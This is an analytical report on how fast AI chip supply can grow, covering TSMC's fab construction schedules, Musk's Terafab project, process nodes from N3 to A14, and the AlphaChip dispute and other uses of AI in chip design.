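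Customer demand probably contributed to the changes, as well as labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, a review of fabs that received American subsidies, finds that demand appeared to influence some schedules. TSMC had little reason to hurry a second expensive American fab in 2023, before its shortage of N3 wafers. It can wait for stronger demand before installing a fab's tools, which cost more than the building.

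In Taiwan, TSMC plans to move much faster with the additional N3 fab in Tainan that Wei announced at the same October call.

| Fab | Start of construction or announcement | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | construction began in 2021 | end of 2024 | about 3½ years |
| Arizona, second | under construction by April 2024 | third quarter of 2027, planned | at least 3¼ years |
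| Tainan, additional N3 fab | announced in October 2026 | first half of 2028, planned | 14–20 months |

The date for the second Arizona fab comes from a TSMC statement published by the Phoenix development agency GPEC. In it, TSMC describes construction as continuing, so work had started earlier and the real interval is longer.

Wei said in April that construction takes two to three years, which is hard to reconcile with the Tainan schedule. TSMC may have started work on the site before the announcement. It already has N3 fabs in the same science park, so it can copy a familiar design and use crews who have built it before. Even so, 14 to 20 months would be shorter than the Taiwanese average of 642 days, or 21 months, that VerWey found for the 2010s. The date is a plan that TSMC made while toolmakers were struggling to keep up.

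TSMC's other new N3 fabs follow a similar timetable. Another fab in Tainan is due to start production in the first half of 2027, and the second fab in Japan in 2028. None of these fabs will add much capacity before 2028, because each needs time to ramp up.

Customers and the American government want more production in the United States, but building fabs there takes TSMC longer and lowers its profits. The company expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points over the next several years. It can easily afford this at its present margins.

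### Building nearly 20 plants at once

Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under way, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The 13 in Taiwan include advanced packaging plants as well as wafer fabs. The total is four to five times TSMC's historical norm, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026).

The number of plants is a poor guide to how soon the capacity will arrive. If all 18 or 19 were full wafer fabs costing $20 billion each, they would cost about $370 billion in total. TSMC's 2026 budget of $60–64 billion would cover about a sixth of that. The real total is lower because packaging plants cost less and TSMC has already paid for some of the work. Still, unless its budgets grow a great deal, TSMC will be equipping these plants for years. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expects total spending in 2026–2028 to be substantially higher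 than in the previous three years.

#### Pressure on toolmakers

Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, described the effect on suppliers at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September. AsiaAI.FYI, drawing on a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives TSMC's successive forecasts of the equipment it would need in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Equipment needed for 2026 |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | initial estimate |
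| First quarter of 2026 | 1.5 times the initial estimate |
| July 2026 | 1.9 times the initial estimate |

Chipmakers normally reserve scarce tools 18 to 24 months ahead, so toolmakers could not have prepared for the July figure, which they would have needed to expect in 2024. They can speed up some deliveries by drawing on stocks, adding shifts or postponing other customers' orders, but they depend on their own suppliers.

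Toolmakers have good reason to be careful about expanding. When delivery times grow, chipmakers may order early and order more than they need, then cancel if demand weakens. AsiaAI.FYI warns of this "bullwhip effect", in which small changes in demand for a final product cause much larger swings for suppliers further up the chain. A toolmaker that doubled its factories in response to TSMC's 2026 forecast could find them half empty in 2029. TSMC was wary of its customers' forecasts for the same reason.

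#### Pressure on builders and staff

Skilled workers are also hard to share among so many sites. Building one large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, equivalent to 9,000 to 12,000 people working for 20 months at 2,000 hours a year. Some of these workers are specialists who can't easily be replaced. Entegris reports that a single large project may need 500 to 800 welders at its peak, more than many regions can supply.

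If TSMC staggers its projects, the same crews can move from one to the next. Welders who finish the pipes at one fab can start at another while installers bring in the first fab's tools. A steady series of fabs also gives contractors a reason to train workers and keep them, and crews become faster with practice. But a delay at one fab also delays the next.

To staff each new fab, TSMC also has to move experienced engineers from its existing fabs to qualify tools and train new workers, just when it is trying to produce as many wafers as possible at those existing fabs. The shortage of workers is worse in the United States. Only about 3% of American engineering students enter the chip industry, according to The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026). The article reports that McKinsey and an industry partner expect the worst shortages in the states where companies plan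 most of their new fabs, including Arizona and Texas.

A US tax credit adds to the rush. It covers 35% of investment in chip production, but only for fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deadline encourages companies to start building in the same year, when they will compete for the same workers.

### Terafab: can a newcomer do it faster?

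#### What Musk wants to build

Elon Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. He argued that existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly to supply his planned robots, cars and orbital data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that he wants to put logic, memory, packaging, testing and mask-making in one building. Engineers could then make a chip, test it and change the masks without shipping anything between sites.

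This could save time in development, when shipping and waiting for outside companies add weeks to each round of changes. It would do little to shorten the months that a wafer spends in the fab. It also requires Terafab to learn several difficult businesses at once. Neither TSMC, which makes processors, nor SK Hynix, which makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), does both.

Musk aims to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of power. He put the world's current output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts. IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026) gives a target of 100,000 wafers a month, rising later to a million.

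These targets don't fit together well. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 231,000 wafers, most of them for memory. At that rate, a million wafers a month would support about 52 gigawatts a year, a twentieth of Musk's goal of a terawatt. The first target of 100,000 wafers a month would support about five gigawatts. Musk's chips for space will run hotter than ordinary ones, so each wafer may account for more power, but probably not 20 times more. A terawatt a year would also need about 3,500 EUV scanners, five times as many as Patel expects to exist in 2030.

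#### Money, partners and permits

The first phase is much smaller. In August, the governor of Texas announced a $16.8 billion investment that would create 3,000 jobs (Kite, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*). By Exyte's estimate, this is less than the cost of one large, fully equipped fab. It could pay for a smaller fab or a large building with only some of its tools. SpaceX's filings with Grimes County, north-west of Houston, mention $55 billion and possibly as much as $119 billion (Jalopnik, 2026, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*).

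The county waived SpaceX's property tax in return for $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years. The federal tax credit would be worth $5.9 billion if all of the first phase qualified. But people at a public hearing were angry about a June filing that described plans to take water from a nearby reservoir and generate electricity from natural gas.

Intel joined Terafab in April and is due to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging, which matters because SpaceX and Tesla have no process of their own for making advanced chips. However, SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, dates and spending, according to a SpaceX filing with the American financial regulator described in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026).

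Construction of Terafab is under way and runs until the end of 2028. The data company Dodge ranked the first phase as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (Origo, 2026). *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that the county was still reviewing some permits in early December.

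#### The timetable

Musk told investors on 20 October that Terafab aimed to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and to start volume production in the second half of 2028. He acknowledged considerable uncertainty, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). A research fab in Austin will make the test chip, which will contain SRAM, a simple kind of memory. Engineers often start with SRAM because its regular grid of cells makes faults easy to locate.

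Musk's schedule leaves 21 to 26 months from October 2026 for construction, installation and qualification. Terafab would start production in April 2029 at the average American pace of 918 days, or in 2030 at the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab. To meet the schedule, companies that have never run an advanced fab would have to build one on a new site in Texas about as fast as fabs are built in Taiwan.

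Musk's companies have built car and battery factories quickly, which should help them build the shell, but the tools are a greater risk. Terafab's staff asked several leading toolmakers for prices and delivery times in April 2026. With lead times of 18 to 24 months, tools ordered then would arrive between October 2027 and April 2028, which might be early enough for volume production in 2028. Tools ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of that year, which would be too late unless toolmakers gave Terafab priority.

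Terafab also has to develop or license a manufacturing process and then transfer it to the new fab. The SRAM chip will be the first public evidence of progress. A working chip in mid-2027 would show that the Austin team can make functioning transistors, but not that it can make large processors with an acceptable yield. A delay of several months would make production in 2028 very unlikely.

#### TSMC's condition

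TSMC could provide the missing experience. In June, Wei only wished Musk well. By October, he was telling investors that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab and had sent teams to assess other sites in Texas. He left the question of ownership open but insisted that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

Musk has said that his companies will build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC might rent part of it. Infobae's *TSMC confirma conversaciones para colaborar con el proyecto de chips* (2026) explains Wei's condition as a way for TSMC to keep control of its production. TSMC's process recipes are its most valuable asset, and it would be unlikely to want to share them in a complex where its competitor Intel is a partner.

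The two positions would allow a deal in which TSMC rents a finished building and runs its own fab inside. TSMC would save some of the time it needs to acquire land, get permits and build the shell. It would still have to find tools and trained staff, which are already scarce for its own 20 plants. Such a deal would probably affect where TSMC adds capacity more than how much it adds by 2028. Terafab would still lack TSMC's process for the rest of the complex. Neither company has announced an agreement.

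### What Intel and Samsung can add

Intel and Samsung have an advantage over Terafab because they already run advanced fabs. Samsung has Tesla and Nvidia as customers, and Intel could use its EMIB technology to package some accelerators from 2027.

Intel and Samsung have both built slowly in the United States. According to an older report by TrendForce, Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung postponed its Texas plant to 2025. Both dates then slipped further. In February 2025, Intel said the first Ohio fab would begin operating in 2030 or 2031. Weak demand was an important reason in both cases, as neither company had enough outside customers to justify equipping a new fab.

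That could change now that TSMC can't serve everyone, but customers would still have to adapt their designs. Suppose a company began moving an existing accelerator to Intel or Samsung at the end of 2026 and reached tape-out in a year, the short end of the usual range. Making, packaging and testing the first production chips would take about another six months, so they would ship in mid-2028 at the earliest. TSMC's additional N3 fab in Tainan should also be starting production by then.

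## Bringing in a new process node: from N3 to N2 and A14

Unlike a new fab, a new process node raises computing power by putting more transistors on each wafer and reducing the power each transistor uses. TSMC started volume production on N3 in 2022 and on its successor, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. It plans to follow with A14 in the second half of 2028. These nodes are about three years apart, whereas two years used to be normal.

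### How TSMC develops a node

Work on a new node begins with choosing a transistor. TSMC's researchers test designs and materials long before the company commits to one. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes transistors made from carbon nanotubes and others with channels a few atoms thick, and expects it may use this kind of research in ten years or more. Once the company has chosen a transistor, engineers have to turn one good example in a laboratory into billions on every wafer.

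| Stage | What happens | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline process | Engineers settle on a complete recipe that produces working transistors and wiring | Test wafers |
| Yield learning | They find the causes of faults and change the recipe | Test wafers and analysis |
| Design kit | They write the rules and models that customers need to design chips | Measurements on test wafers, then software work |
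| Customer design | Customers and their suppliers design circuits and tape out chips | Engineering work and computing |
| Reliability qualification | Engineers run chips hot and at high voltage to imitate years of use | Weeks or months of testing |
| Risk production | The fab makes customers' first chips while yields may still be low | Full passes through the fab |
| Volume ramp | TSMC installs more tools and copies the recipe to other fabs | Tools, cleanrooms and wafers |

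The stages overlap, and TSMC also works on more than one node at a time. In 2025, it was raising N2's yield and qualifying its reliability while a separate team set up the baseline process for A14.

Better analysis can shorten yield learning. An engineer who finds the cause of a fault after one batch of wafers instead of three saves two trips through the fab, and AI models that suggest the next experiment could do the same. But someone still has to run a wafer through the fab to confirm that the fix works. A lack of money probably isn't holding TSMC back, since the NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) it spent on research and development in 2025 was only about a fifth of its capital spending.

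Customers' design work takes about as long as the last part of process development. In November 2026, TSMC announced that version 0.9 of the A14 design kit was ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). The industry considers this version stable enough for designing real products. A company that starts at the end of 2026 and needs a year to reach tape-out would have its first silicon in early 2028. Fabricating and packaging the production chips then takes another four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. The chips would therefore be ready in the second half of 2028, with very little time to correct mistakes along the way. If TSMC finished the manufacturing process six months early but released the design kit on the same date, few customers would have a chip ready to make.

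#### How far A14 still has to go

In July 2026, TSMC reported a yield of close to 90% for a 256-megabit SRAM memory block on A14. The block is tiny, so this yield doesn't mean that A14 is almost finished. TSMC gives A14's SRAM density as about 48 megabits per square millimetre, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, so the block covers little more than 5 square millimetres.

Suppose faults occur at random and any fault ruins a die. A phone chip of 100 square millimetres has about 19 times the area of the block, so only 14% of phone dies would work (0.9 to the power of 19). An accelerator die of 800 square millimetres would almost never work. For 70% of dies to work, the fault rate would have to fall by a factor of five to six for the phone chip and more than 40 for the accelerator.

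This calculation is too pessimistic, because most of a processor has less tightly packed transistors than SRAM and so is less sensitive to faults, and because designers can include spare circuits. The calculation still shows why TSMC needs two more years of wafers, and why a node can be ready for phones well before it is ready for accelerators.

### N2's first year in production

N2 is the first TSMC node to use nanosheet transistors. In a transistor, a gate switches the current through a channel on and off. On N3, the channel is an upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. On N2, the channel is a stack of flat sheets, and the gate wraps all the way around each one. This gives the gate better control of the current, so less current leaks when the transistor is off, as Jacobs explains in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*.

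Five N2 fabs were due to begin ramping up in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). TSMC told customers that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had at the same stage, even though N2 uses a new transistor.

N2 provided 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, Market Business News reports. Those shares imply about $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion. N3 provided 33% in the third quarter. If an N2 wafer costs at least as much as an N3 wafer, TSMC shipped at most a quarter as many N2 wafers as N3 wafers that quarter, or at most about 40,000 a month. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) gives TSMC's total shipments for the quarter as 4.5 million wafers, so N2 made up less than 3% of them.

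Capacity is higher than shipments during a ramp, because wafers take months to pass through a new line. TSMC doesn't publish N2's capacity, and press estimates differ. In late 2025, a Taiwanese newspaper expected 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to PurePC's *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm*. N3 took three years to approach 160,000. By August 2026, the estimate in TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) was 100,000. N3 and N5 together brought in more than seven times as much revenue as N2, although PurePC had suggested that N2 might bring in more than both combined by the third quarter of 2026.

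TSMC's own forecasts give growth rates rather than wafer counts. In the spring, it showed customers a chart with N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling in two years. Wei told investors in July that the growth rate was now higher. According to 张, he said in October that annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027.

Part of that doubling will come from existing fabs. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers during 2026, it would average 60,000 for the year. Keeping it at 100,000 throughout 2027 would raise annual capacity by two-thirds without adding any machines.

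Customers have already reserved most of this growth. Culpium reported in early 2026 that large blocks of N2 capacity were nearly sold out for two years, and that TSMC was asking customers to apply for wafers as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027.

### What TSMC claims for each node

N2 and A14 are major nodes, while A16 is a version of N2 that moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wires compete for space on the front, and thin power wires waste some voltage. A16 brings power straight to the transistors from behind. TSMC has kept most of the front unchanged, so customers may not have to redesign much, according to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*.

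| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | or power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | +15% for mixed designs, up to +20% for logic |
| A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | +8–10% | −15–20% | +8–10% |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | close to +20% |

A designer can't get the full speed gain and the full power saving at once. Keeping the old speed gives much more computing per watt. Running the chip faster gives more computing per wafer, but the chip also uses more power because it has more transistors.

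| Step | Same speed: per wafer | Same speed: per watt | Faster: per wafer | Faster: per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | +15–20% | +33–43% | +27–38% | +10–15% |
| N2P to A16 | +8–10% | +18–25% | +17–21% | +8–10% |
| N2 to A14 | about +20% | +33–43% | +32–38% | +10–15% |

These results follow from TSMC's figures and assume equal yields. For example, a chip that uses 30% less power does 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much computing per watt.

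With three years between major nodes, designers who keep chip speed the same get about 10–13% more computing per watt each year and about 5–6% more per wafer. Those who choose higher speed instead get about 8–11% more computing per wafer each year, but less than 5% more per watt.

The gains for a whole accelerator system are smaller because a new logic node does little to reduce the power that HBM, networking and cooling use. If the processor dies use two-thirds of a system's power, cutting their consumption by 30% reduces the total by 20%, and computing per watt rises by 25% instead of 43%.

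SRAM, which also takes up a lot of space on a processor, hasn't always shrunk as fast as logic. Hardwareluxx reports that SRAM density increased by only 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. TSMC promises 28% for A14, so A14 may help memory-heavy chips more than N2 does.

All of these numbers come from TSMC, which has an interest in making each new node look attractive, and none is a measurement of a finished accelerator. They also depend on what TSMC compares. In November, TSMC claimed a 14% speed gain or a 23% power reduction for A14 over N2P. Since N2P is about 5% faster than N2, A14 would be almost 20% faster than N2, a larger gain than TSMC had claimed in July. The November comparison includes TSMC's latest ready-made logic cells.

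### Gains that don't come from the node

Some of the improvements TSMC presents with a new node don't require it. TSMC claims that A14 chips can be 50% more energy-efficient than ordinary N2P chips when designers use the latest cells, which are fast where timing is tight and efficient elsewhere. According to TSMC's breakdown, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, similar cells already bring a 23% gain on N2U, a later version of N2. Moving from N2U to A14 adds another 22% (1.50 ÷ 1.23 = 1.22), so about half of the 50% gain is available without the new node. Nearly all of the density gain does depend on the node, since in the same breakdown N2U has only 2% more logic density than N2P, compared with 23% more for A14.

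TSMC expects energy efficiency to rise by a factor of 2.3 between N3P and A12, a version of A14 with power wires on the back of the chip. N3P entered volume production in 2024 and TSMC plans A12 for 2029, so the expected gain is about 18% a year. That includes gains from changes to cell libraries and chip designs as well as to the process.

TSMC also expects larger packages and stacked dies to raise computing capacity 87-fold in five years, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026). Better transistors can't account for most of that increase if they improve efficiency only 2.3-fold over a similar period. CoWoS packages are due to grow from 5.5 times to more than 14 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. A bigger package needs more silicon and more electricity, so it raises computing per package much more than computing per wafer or per watt.

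Better chip design adds further gains. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can do roughly twice as many calculations with similar circuits, if the AI model still works well at the lower precision. Better links between chips also help, as Patel's comparison of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell suggests. A company can make such improvements every year or two without waiting for TSMC, but many can be made only once. For example, a designer who has gone from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers has little room to go lower.

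### How long accelerators wait for a new node

N3 became the main node for AI accelerators only in its fourth year of volume production. The delay looks shorter when measured from the start of production on the version of N3 that each chip uses.

| Accelerator | Version of N3 | That version's first volume production | Accelerator in production | Years after that version | Years after first N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
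| Google TPU v7 | N3E | 2023 | 2025 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | 2024 | early 2026 | about 2 | 3–4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | 2024 | late 2026, planned | about 2 | about 4 |

Some of this wait was specific to N3, whose first version was expensive and had poor yields. The remaining two years are roughly how long designers need to ship a chip after choosing a proven process, so even a node that worked well from the start would probably involve some delay.

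N2 should reach accelerators sooner. AMD plans to use it for some of the dies in its MI400 accelerators, soon after the node's first volume production. Jacobs notes that TSMC usually starts a node with small mobile chips, but N2's early production also includes AI and high-performance computing chips. According to Hardwareluxx, TSMC expects about four times as many new tape-outs for N2 in its second year as N5 had, mostly because of AI and high-performance computing. That category also includes server and PC processors, so only some of its tape-outs are for accelerators.

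A chip that tapes out in 2026 could reach volume production in 2027 if it needs no major corrections. Accelerators therefore seem likely to use N2 on a large scale in 2027 or 2028, two to three years after the node's first volume production instead of three to four. Patel was more cautious in March 2026, when he considered N2 suitable only for mobile chips. A delay to AMD's chips would support his view.

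### Why phones come first

Die size is the main reason. If 70% of phone dies of 100 square millimetres work, only about 6% of accelerator dies of 800 square millimetres would be fault-free at the same fault rate. Once the phone yield reaches 90%, the accelerator yield is about 43%. Nvidia can raise the usable share by switching off faulty units, but a new node still wastes far more of each wafer than a mature one.

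Phone makers also place large, predictable orders and release new models every year. Apple bought more than half of the early N2 capacity, according to PurePC. These orders pay for the first fabs, and the wafers help TSMC find faults before it makes larger dies for other customers.

AI companies now have more reason to adopt a new node early. Nvidia bought $23.3 billion of TSMC's services in 2025, more than Apple's $20.7 billion, according to Culpium's analysis of TSMC data. Accelerators also sell for so much that their designers can accept a lower yield than a phone maker could. And while N3 capacity is short, N2 wafers come from different production lines. Phone makers still compete strongly for those wafers, since Qualcomm and MediaTek plan to use N2P for their next high-end phone chips.

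A16, which delivers power from the back of the chip, will be a better test of whether accelerators can be the first chips made on a new node. Wei said in October that some AI accelerators may use this kind of power delivery but that phones such as the iPhone do not, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*. Phone makers will therefore not help TSMC learn to make A16 in volume, though A16 shares much of its process with N2. TSMC was aiming for volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026, but in November that was still a target and A16 had no revenue, according to Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*. Intel already ships chips with this kind of power delivery on its 18A node.

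TSMC plans to return to the older pattern with A14. Customers can use the basic version for phones and other chips from 2028, and A12, which adds power delivery from the back, follows in 2029. More customers are working with A14 than were working with N2 at the same stage, and Wei expects A14 to become a larger node.

### What a year would be worth

Suppose TSMC started A14 in the second half of 2027, a year ahead of plan, and A14 output then grew as slowly as N2's did. N2 shipped very few wafers in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue suggests about 13,000 a month in the second quarter and 40,000 a month in the third. If the fourth quarter reaches 60,000 a month, the average for the year will be about 30,000 a month, or 350,000 in total.

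At the same speed, the chips from an A14 wafer would do about 20% more computing than those from an N2 wafer. Even if all 350,000 wafers went into accelerators, the gain would equal the computing done by chips from about 70,000 N2 wafers. That is about 6% of the estimated 1.1 to 1.25 million N3 wafers AI used in 2026. If designers ran their chips faster and accepted the higher power use, the gain would be around 10%. If phone makers took three-quarters of the wafers, as they might in a node's first year, the gain would fall to between 1.5% and 2.5%. AI will probably use many more wafers by 2028, which would make these percentages smaller.

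This assumes that A14 wafers replace N2 wafers. If TSMC made A14 wafers in an additional fab, total output would rise much more, but the extra output would come from the fab, which could have made N2 wafers instead. TSMC plans to more than double the N2 family's capacity for 2027, which would add far more computing than the 20% per wafer that a better node adds.

An early node would be worth more to a company that has enough chips but too little electricity. It could do 33–43% more computing per watt with A14 processors than with N2 ones. But with only 350,000 wafers, most new accelerators would still use older nodes.

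The benefit would also last longer if every later node arrived a year early. AI companies would then always have chips one year further along, with about 10–13% more computing per watt at any given date. To provide that benefit at full scale, TSMC would need fabs and tools a year early too. It has begun preparing A14 capacity for 2028, when the process is due. If A14 were ready in 2027, TSMC could use it widely only by converting N2 lines, which would produce nothing while engineers changed the tools.

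## AI in chip design: from AlphaChip to design agents

A new process node is useful only once customers have designed chips for it. AI can act on chip design more directly than on a fab or a manufacturing process, because engineers do nearly all design work on computers. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), designing a leading-edge chip takes a team of several hundred people 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. The paper comes from Verkor, a start-up that builds AI agents for chip design.

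### Where the design time goes

| Stage | What engineers produce | What AI tools have done |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The chip's main blocks, their sizes and the links between them | Search through many combinations of sizes |
| Circuit description | Code that defines how data moves on each clock tick | Write code, invent circuits for arithmetic |
| Verification | Evidence that the code works as intended | Write tests, trace faults |
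| Physical layout | The position of every block, logic gate and wire | Place large blocks, draw small reusable cells |

Verification is the only stage with good figures. Wong and colleagues estimate that it takes up to 70% of project effort, and Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that it accounts for more than half of total spending. Neither figure shows how much calendar time verification takes, because many engineers can verify different blocks at once, but Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calls it the longest stage. The split among the other three stages varies from chip to chip.

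The time verification takes limits how much AI can shorten a design by speeding up the other stages. Suppose a design takes 24 months and verification accounts for 60% of that. If AI cut the other three stages to nothing, the design would still take more than 14 months. Halving only the verification time would shorten the design to about 17 months.

Wong and colleagues explain that the first 90% of verification test cases usually go quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of specially written tests. They also estimate that chip complexity rises by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so each year's chips need roughly 25% more work than the previous year's (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Some of AI's help will therefore go into keeping schedules from getting longer.

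### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip is Google's best-known attempt to automate part of a chip's physical layout. A processor contains dozens or hundreds of large ready-made blocks called macros, most of them memories. Engineers have to place the macros before they can finish the layout, and a poor arrangement leads to long wires and late signals. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

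Google treated the problem as a game. Its software divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time, each placement counting as a move. After the last move, a simpler program places the remaining logic in clusters, and the software calculates a cost:

**cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion**

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. For one arrangement of a small processor called Ariane, the three scaled values were 0.092, 0.509 and 0.829, which gives a cost of 0.761. The software receives the negative of this number as its reward and adjusts its future moves to raise the reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The cost is a stand-in for what designers want, such as low power use and signals that arrive on time, which take much longer to calculate.

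The software can also train on other chips first. Before the main tests, Google trained it on 20 blocks from its TPUs for 48 hours. On Ariane, a version without this pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results the pre-trained version achieved in six hours.

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first described the method and claimed that its placements matched or beat those of human experts. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published a fuller version in *Nature* in June 2021. They reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than human ones on all key measures.

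Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in Google's Axion server processor. The paper also describes a May 2020 test in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Google ran this test itself and has not published the layouts.

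### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first challenge to AlphaChip came from inside Google, where a group that included the chip-design researcher Igor Markov wrote a paper in 2022 claiming that simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout. It keeps the changes that improve the layout's score and, early on, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. A Google committee declined to publish the paper because it found that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

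In February 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent test and also found that annealing and human experts did better. Markov then combined the two studies in a critique, released in June 2023 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He alleged selective reporting in the *Nature* paper and said that others could not reproduce its results. *Nature* had meanwhile opened a second review. According to Goldie and colleagues, it ended in the paper's favour in April 2024, and that September *Nature* published an addendum upholding the paper.

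Google's reply to the critics, also from November 2024, concentrated on how the San Diego group had run AlphaChip. The group answered with new experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised for a peer-reviewed journal in late 2025, changed the tests as follows:

| Google's objection | What the San Diego group changed |
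|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from Google's own pre-trained model, released in August 2024 |
| Too little computing: 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Used 256 processes and 8 GPUs, with more time |
| Training stopped too early | Ran 400 rounds instead of the 200 that Google's instructions suggest |
| Old 45- and 12-nanometre test chips | Added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's public version of Ariane |
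| Comparison with newer commercial software | Also ran the 2019 version of that software |

AlphaChip still did worse overall. Across nine tests, annealing gave shorter wires in seven and a better score on the placement objective in six, although AlphaChip had fewer timing problems in more than half. Human experts generally did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on large designs. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine tests. On one 7-nanometre test, even the 2019 version of that program needed 13% less wire than AlphaChip, though AlphaChip's timing was slightly better.

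The difference in computing time was much larger. For one mid-sized design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and the commercial program used fewer than three.

Cheng and colleagues also question the score that AlphaChip learns to reduce. Among 30 layouts with low scores, a lower score went with somewhat shorter wires and lower power, but was barely related to better timing. In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Google said that AI often learns from imperfect stand-ins for the real goal. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word.

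Pre-training gave mixed results. On three versions of Ariane, pre-training did not make AlphaChip noticeably faster, contrary to Google's findings. On a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model succeeded, but simulated annealing again found a better layout.

These tests can't settle how well AlphaChip works inside Google. TPU designs are secret, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the blocks that matter most to the company. Google's licences for commercial design software also forbid it to publish comparisons. Google and its critics both have a stake in the outcome. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Kahng helped create one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case. The TPUs show that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, but they don't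 show that those layouts are better than what Google's engineers could have made with other tools.

Even if Google is right, AlphaChip would do little to increase the number of dies on a wafer. Goldie and colleagues say they treat area as a fixed limit and don't try to reduce it, so any gain is in power, timing or design time. The time saved may be modest, since the human experts in the San Diego study needed less than 12 hours for each design. However, real projects repeat this step many times as the design changes.

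### AI-designed circuits inside larger chips

Nvidia has applied AI to smaller, more repetitive problems. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports Dally's description of this work at the company's GTC conference in March 2026. Each time Nvidia moves to a new process, it needs new layouts for 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small building blocks that contain logic gates or store single bits. A program called NVCell proposes layouts, then uses reinforcement learning to correct any that break the foundry's rules. It does overnight on one GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months, and Dally says the cells are at least as good as those designed by people.

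That saves 80 months of one engineer's work. It may shorten the schedule by much less than ten months, because some engineers can work on the cells while others plan the architecture and write code.

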